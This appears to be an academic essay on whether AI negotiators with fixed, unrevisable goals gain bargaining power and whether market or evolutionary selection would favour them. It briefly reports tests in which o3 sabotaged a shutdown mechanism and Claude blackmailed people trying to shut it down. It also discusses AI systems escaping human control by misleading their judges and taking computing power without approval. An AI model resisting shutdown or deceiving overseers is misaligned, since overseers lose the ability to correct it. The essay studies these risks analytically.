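Human institutions drift partly because their members die and new members read the founding documents differently. A digital institution could avoid this by storing exact copies of its goals, and of the AI systems that understand them, in many places. Error-correcting codes would let it repair any copy that decayed. In a case the founders had not foreseen, the institution could restart an original system and ask it what the goals required. It could also check its working systems against the stored originals and reset any that had changed.

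This argument has demanding conditions. Someone must be able to build AI that reliably pursues the chosen goals, and the institution must be able to run without depending on people who might change their minds. It must also withstand outside attack, so Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it and give it the means to defend itself. They claim that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one.

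Even if this argument is right, the ability to preserve a goal doesn't show a rival that the owner will use it, because the storage that keeps an old goal intact can just as easily hold a replacement. The argument's implications for bargaining are also limited because it requires an institution with overwhelming power. An institution with no serious rivals has few hard bargains left to make, and one with serious rivals might not survive long enough to keep its goals.

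Joint control could make it easier to see that a settlement is permanent. If several powerful AI systems built an institution to enforce a settlement, and all of them had to consent to any change, each would know that no other could revise the settlement alone. The settlement would then be permanent even though the systems' own goals might still change.

### What a fixed goal costs its owner

Leskelä notes that automatic commitment devices can't adapt to events their designers didn't foresee. Cold War militaries nearly launched nuclear weapons by mistake because of things as mundane as unusual weather. A fixed bargaining goal has the same weakness on a smaller scale, and the worked bargain gives a rough idea of the resulting loss.

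Suppose that in one bargain out of five, the flexible rival has another offer worth 0.34 and will therefore turn down 0.3. A company that can revise its model learns of the offer and lowers its demand from 0.7 to 0.65, while a company with a fixed goal gets no deal. If the company can prove that its goal is fixed, its rivals concede in the other four bargains and it averages 0.56, more than the 0.5 it would get by visibly remaining flexible. If rivals had such an offer in more than about 29 per cent of bargains, the company would do better not to fix the goal, even with perfect proof.

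A temporary lock would be more profitable. The company could wait until it knew about the rival's other offer, bind itself to 0.7 or 0.65 accordingly, and remove the lock once the deal was signed. It would average 0.69. A permanent goal has an advantage only when one commitment must cover many encounters that the owner can't prepare for separately, such as a promise to retaliate against any attack over several decades.

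If rivals can't tell a fixed goal from one that its owner would revise under pressure, they have to treat the two alike, either conceding to both or holding out for half against both.

| Average payoff | Rivals concede | Rivals hold out for half |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.56 | 0 |
| Revisable goal that looks fixed | 0.69 | 0.50 |

If enough owners have fixed their goals, rivals concede, but they concede equally to an owner who displays the same goal without having fixed it. Rivals hold out when too few owners have fixed their goals, and then only an owner who can still revise the goal gets a deal. Fixing the goal lowers the owner's payoff by 0.13 per bargain in the first case and 0.50 in the second, and it doesn't win the owner a better offer in either case.

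## Whether competition would select AI systems with unrevisable goals

An owner who chose freely would keep an AI negotiator's goal revisable, since fixing it lowers the owner's payoff whether rivals concede or hold out. But evolution can spread a trait that nobody chose. Models of preference evolution assume that earning more leads to more copies. This is reasonable for animals, which turn food into offspring, but an AI system multiplies only when somebody runs more copies of it. Success in bargaining therefore helps it spread only if whoever runs the copies benefits from that success.

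### Who makes the copies

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three, because developers build new versions from old ones and competitors imitate whatever succeeds. If he is right, AI systems will undergo some kind of selection, but which traits it favours depends on who does the selecting.

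| Who selects | What leads to more copies | Do bargaining gains count? | Does a permanent goal help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Test scores, sales and funding | Only if tests or buyers reward them | No, it prevents correction |
| Customers | Usefulness to the buyer | Yes, when they buy a negotiator | Rarely, since they lose control of it |
| Users who copy successful users | Results that others report | Yes, if the results come from bargaining | No, they copy settings that anyone can change |
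| AI systems that design successors | Whatever brings in computing power | Yes | Possibly |

Developers do much of the selecting today. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) compares their work to biological evolution. Fine-tuning an existing model resembles inheritance, new data and training objectives supply variation, and benchmark scores direct funding and deployment towards some models. Skill at bargaining affects this process only if a benchmark measures it or a customer pays for it.

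Customers select AI systems for usefulness, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that this makes the systems submissive, even sycophantic, because they succeed by satisfying their users. That seems plausible for a chatbot, but a company that buys a negotiator wants it to be obedient to the company and tough with everyone else. Hadfield and Koh describe a game in which people choose their AI agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. People often do best with agents that are less desperate for a deal than they are themselves, but if everyone chooses such agents, many deals may fail. Hadfield and Koh also cite experiments that found large differences in how well AI agents bargain, so customers could choose agents on that basis.

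Imitation comes closest to the evolutionary models. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who tell one another which AI model they use, what general attitude they have given it and how well it has done. Less successful users tend to copy more successful ones. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents sell answers to arithmetic problems, and new agents receive slightly altered copies of the standing instructions that successful agents used. If the agents bargained instead, either process could spread stubbornness. But a user can change a model, attitude or instruction in a minute, so even if every agent came to have a stubborn instruction, users could still replace it.

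Unrevisable goals are most likely to be selected when AI systems choose their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will decide, at least at first, which systems receive computing power and therefore which lineages grow. If systems later obtained computing power for themselves, they could turn bargaining gains directly into more copies of themselves without an owner's approval. Hadfield and Koh point out that an AI might change its own preferences if doing so would better serve its present goals. Such a system could also choose a stubborn successor because it would bargain better for those goals.

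A goal that outsiders can't edit would also last longer in such a lineage, whether or not it helped in bargaining. Hadfield and Koh mention tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. These tests suggest that some models will resist interference, but they aren't evidence that resistance helps a model spread, since a developer that sees a model resist has a good reason to retrain it.

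Hendrycks thinks AI systems that can edit their own values would come to value their own propagation above everything else, because any other value would be a handicap. The bargaining models cast doubt on this when rivals can see a system's values. A system that visibly cares only about its own fitness will accept a 30 per cent share rather than nothing, so rivals will offer it no more unless it uses a temporary lock.

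### What developers choose now

Developers' published rules are some evidence of what they are selecting for. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) compares four sets. OpenAI's Model Spec contains rules that neither users nor the businesses building on its models can override, but allows other behaviour to be customised. Anthropic's constitution for Claude combines "hard constraints" with behaviour that operators and users can adjust. Google lets developers vary the filters on its Gemini models for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, but always blocks certain core harms. xAI puts more emphasis on user control, within legal and safety limits.

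All four let customers adjust much of a system's behaviour, presumably including how hard it bargains. The fixed rules forbid certain actions, but they don't set a minimum share of a surplus that the system must demand. They are also fixed only for customers, since the developer can publish new ones. So four large competitors all combine firm limits with adjustable behaviour, and none advertises a system that its own developer cannot correct. This is evidence about what they want to sell today, but it doesn't show that a developer that did otherwise would do worse in the market.

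Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They argue that people who select AI systems with foresight may favour docility and obedience even in a ruthless market, and they compare this to the domestication of animals. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could pose a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision and competed in a truly Darwinian way.

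Foresight helps only if people can recognise the systems they don't want. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models human control as a limit on the copying of systems that people judge to be self-directed. A system can escape this limit by complying or by misleading the people who judge it. Hendrycks adds that people may stop checking once a system has worked well for months. He expects a system so embedded in daily operations that switching it off would be disruptive to last longer than one that is easy to switch off. A goal could become hard to revise in this way without ever helping its owner get a better deal.

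### Machines that copy themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) studies an economy in which machines build more machines. Firms buy machines and decide how much electricity to give them. Each machine's software determines how many copies of itself the machine makes before it starts producing goods for people. Every copy carries the same software, apart from rare errors.

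Suppose a machine has a total output of 3 units. An efficient machine makes 2 units of goods and one copy to replace itself. An error produces a machine that makes 1.9 units of goods and 1.1 copies. If buyers can't tell the two apart, both kinds get the same electricity, and the faulty kind grows by 10 per cent each generation. Ely and Szentes prove that in that case the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

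If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for any machine that copies itself too often. A firm would then lose money by running such a machine, so the machine would get no electricity and make no copies. This lets the efficient economy survive, provided that prices reflect what buyers see. If buyers paid the same for every machine, those that copy themselves too often would still spread.

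In the intermediate case, buyers see how many copies a machine made, but with some random error. Ely and Szentes find that even the smallest error brings back the outcome in which people consume nothing. A machine that copies itself slightly too often gains in proportion to the excess, but as the excess shrinks, its chance of getting caught falls much faster than its gain.

For example, suppose that readings can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, that larger errors are steadily less likely, and that buyers scrap all the copies whenever a reading exceeds 1.1. They have a 12.5 per cent chance of catching a machine that makes 1.05 copies, so its line shrinks by about 8 per cent per generation. But they have only a 0.5 per cent chance of catching one that makes 1.01 copies, so its line grows by about 0.5 per cent per generation.

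The theorem shows where the economy ends up, but not how quickly it gets there. In this example, the faulty line takes about 140 generations to double. If readings were ten times more accurate, the fastest-growing faulty line would take about 14,000 generations. Better transparency could therefore delay this outcome considerably, though the delay would be shorter if AI generations become as short as Hendrycks expects.

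The result also depends on small distortions being almost undetectable. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the machine that makes 1.01 copies 5 per cent of the time, and its line would die out. Ely and Szentes rule this out by assuming that the likelihood of an error changes smoothly, without a sudden cut-off.

Transparency works against self-serving machines in this model because buyers can see the distortion and decline to pay for it. In the worked bargaining example, by contrast, the party who sees the other's stubbornness has to give way to it. The model also can't explain why software would become unrevisable, since it assumes that people can unplug the machines but not modify them.

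### An AI that can only cooperate

Hendrycks expects AI systems with strong constraints to lose to systems with weak ones. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so it does worse whenever breaking the law would benefit it and go unnoticed. By the same reasoning, stubbornness would be a disadvantage, because refusing ever to take less than 70 per cent is also a constraint. But the argument leaves out Schelling's point that giving up an option can change what other people do.

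Ao and Wu include this effect in a model where people use AI agents to play a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Some people are *conditional cooperators*, who get an extra 3 units of satisfaction from mutual cooperation and so would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. The rest are selfish. Nobody can see anyone else's preferences.

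Each player chooses either a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, which does whatever its user wants. Both players see which AI the other has chosen before they act. Without the moral AI, conditional cooperators can cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. Otherwise, each is too likely to face a selfish opponent, and everyone defects.

The moral AI lets a conditional cooperator prove that she will cooperate. Suppose she is the first to use one. Another conditional cooperator will respond by cooperating, which is worth 6 to her instead of 1. A selfish opponent will exploit her, so she gets 0 instead of 1. If *x* is the share of conditional cooperators, the moral AI is worth using when 5*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, or when *x* is above one sixth. The general cutoff is

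(*P* − *S*)/(*R* + *b* − *S*),

where *R* is the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff from mutual defection, *S* the payoff of a lone cooperator, and *b* the extra satisfaction.

If a third of the population are conditional cooperators, 60 per cent of them use the moral AI in equilibrium. The other 40 per cent do just as well by their own standards with an unconstrained AI, since they can cooperate with moral-AI users and still protect themselves from everyone else. The table shows fitness, which leaves out the extra satisfaction.

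| | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators with the moral AI | 1.0 |
| Conditional cooperators with an unconstrained AI | 1.4 |
| Selfish people | 1.8 |

The moral AI makes cooperation possible and leaves nobody with lower fitness than the 1 they would have earned without it. But selfish people gain the most, because they can exploit anyone who has given up the ability to defect. They become more common, and people use the moral AI less and less. When conditional cooperators fall to a sixth of the population, half their initial share, demand for the moral AI disappears and everyone defects again.

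Ao and Wu test this result in three ways, first by making observation imperfect. If each person sees the other's AI only half the time, the cutoff rises from one sixth to one third. The moral AI then attracts no users in the example, and selection against conditional cooperators never begins. Greater transparency makes the commitment more valuable, but it also lets the erosion go further. In this example, Ao and Wu's formula for the cutoff holds only if people see the other's AI more than a third of the time.

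In the second test, the moral AI sometimes fails to bind its user. If it fails 10 per cent of the time, the cutoff falls slightly, from 16.7 to 15.5 per cent. Other people still trust the commitment, but the user can occasionally defect, so demand for the moral AI lasts longer. The share of conditional cooperators can then fall further before it stops. The third test, which allows people to refuse to deal with each other, can change the outcome more fundamentally.

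Hendrycks expects constrained systems to lose in the end, and so do Ao and Wu, but for nearly opposite reasons. Hendrycks thinks a constraint makes a system less competitive from the start. In Ao and Wu's model, people want the constraint because it changes how others behave, but it fails because selfish people benefit from it more than the people who use it.

Their result concerns a commitment to cooperate, and it gives no reason to expect demand for stubborn AI to vanish. A selfish opponent does best by exploiting an AI that can only cooperate, but the best response to an AI that insists on 70 per cent is to accept 30, so the gains go to the side that made the stubborn commitment. People in the model also choose an AI separately for each encounter, so even the moral AI binds them for only one game. Evolution in the model acts on the mix of human preferences, which would presumably change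 far more slowly than developers replace their AI systems.

### Refusing to deal with a stubborn partner

Most of the bargaining examples give agents no choice of partner, but in Ao and Wu's third test, either person can decline to play after seeing the other's AI. Suppose declining gives each of them 0.5. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Even selfish people use it, because otherwise they would have no partners. Everyone gets 3, and selection against conditional cooperators stops.

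The option to refuse can also put conditional cooperators at a disadvantage. If they make up 10 per cent of the population, there is another equilibrium in which they all use the moral AI and turn everyone else away. They refuse nine encounters in ten and average 0.75, while selfish people deal with one another and average 0.95. Without the option to refuse, nobody would use the moral AI when conditional cooperators are this rare, and neither group would have an advantage.

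Wang and Wu go further by letting agents leave one partner for another. A set of partnerships is stable if no two agents could both do better by pairing with each other instead. Agents that care only about the total payoff do badly in some games because they accept unfair divisions of it. A more successful type puts efficiency first and then maximises its own share. When types are visible, two agents of this type who are getting too little from stubborn partners can leave them, find each other and split the surplus evenly, so they don't need to be stubborn to protect themselves.

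This type can lose its advantage when preferences are hidden, because an agent that leaves a bad partner may end up with an impostor. Transparency therefore also helps agents escape from stubborn partners. Wang and Wu assume that agents lose nothing by switching partners, so their model doesn't show how hard switching can become before agents can no longer escape this way.

As a rough illustration, suppose that in the worked bargain a flexible agent can see when its partner is stubborn, and can give up 0.15 to draw another partner from the same population. While stubborn agents are rare, the next partner will almost certainly agree to an even split, so leaving is worth about 0.35, compared with 0.3 from giving way. Flexible agents therefore leave and stubborn ones get nothing, so stubbornness can't spread even though it is fully visible.

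If more than a quarter of agents are stubborn, finding a fair partner takes so long that flexible agents do better by giving way, and stubbornness can then spread. A developer could pass that threshold with a mass release, though it would lose money until then. If drawing a new partner lowers an agent's payoff by more than 0.2, flexible agents never leave, and bargaining works as it did when they couldn't choose partners.

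Avoidance therefore fails when the alternative to a bad deal is worse than the deal. In Ao and Wu's model, the option to refuse is worthless if declining leaves a player worse off than being exploited. In the bargain, a rival gives in if its next best option is worth less than 0.3. Customers of a sole supplier are often in that position, as are neighbouring states whose alternative to a settlement is war.

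But in these cases, such as a rivalry between two states, a few governments or boards decide what to build, and they can anticipate that the other side may build something equally stubborn. This doesn't much resemble evolution in a large population, where the more successful type gradually multiplies. They may still choose stubborn systems, especially if they value a rival's loss almost as much as their own gain, which is how spite survives in small populations. But a temporary lock on a system's goals would usually serve them better, except where a government wants to deter attacks for decades and fears that its successors would back down.
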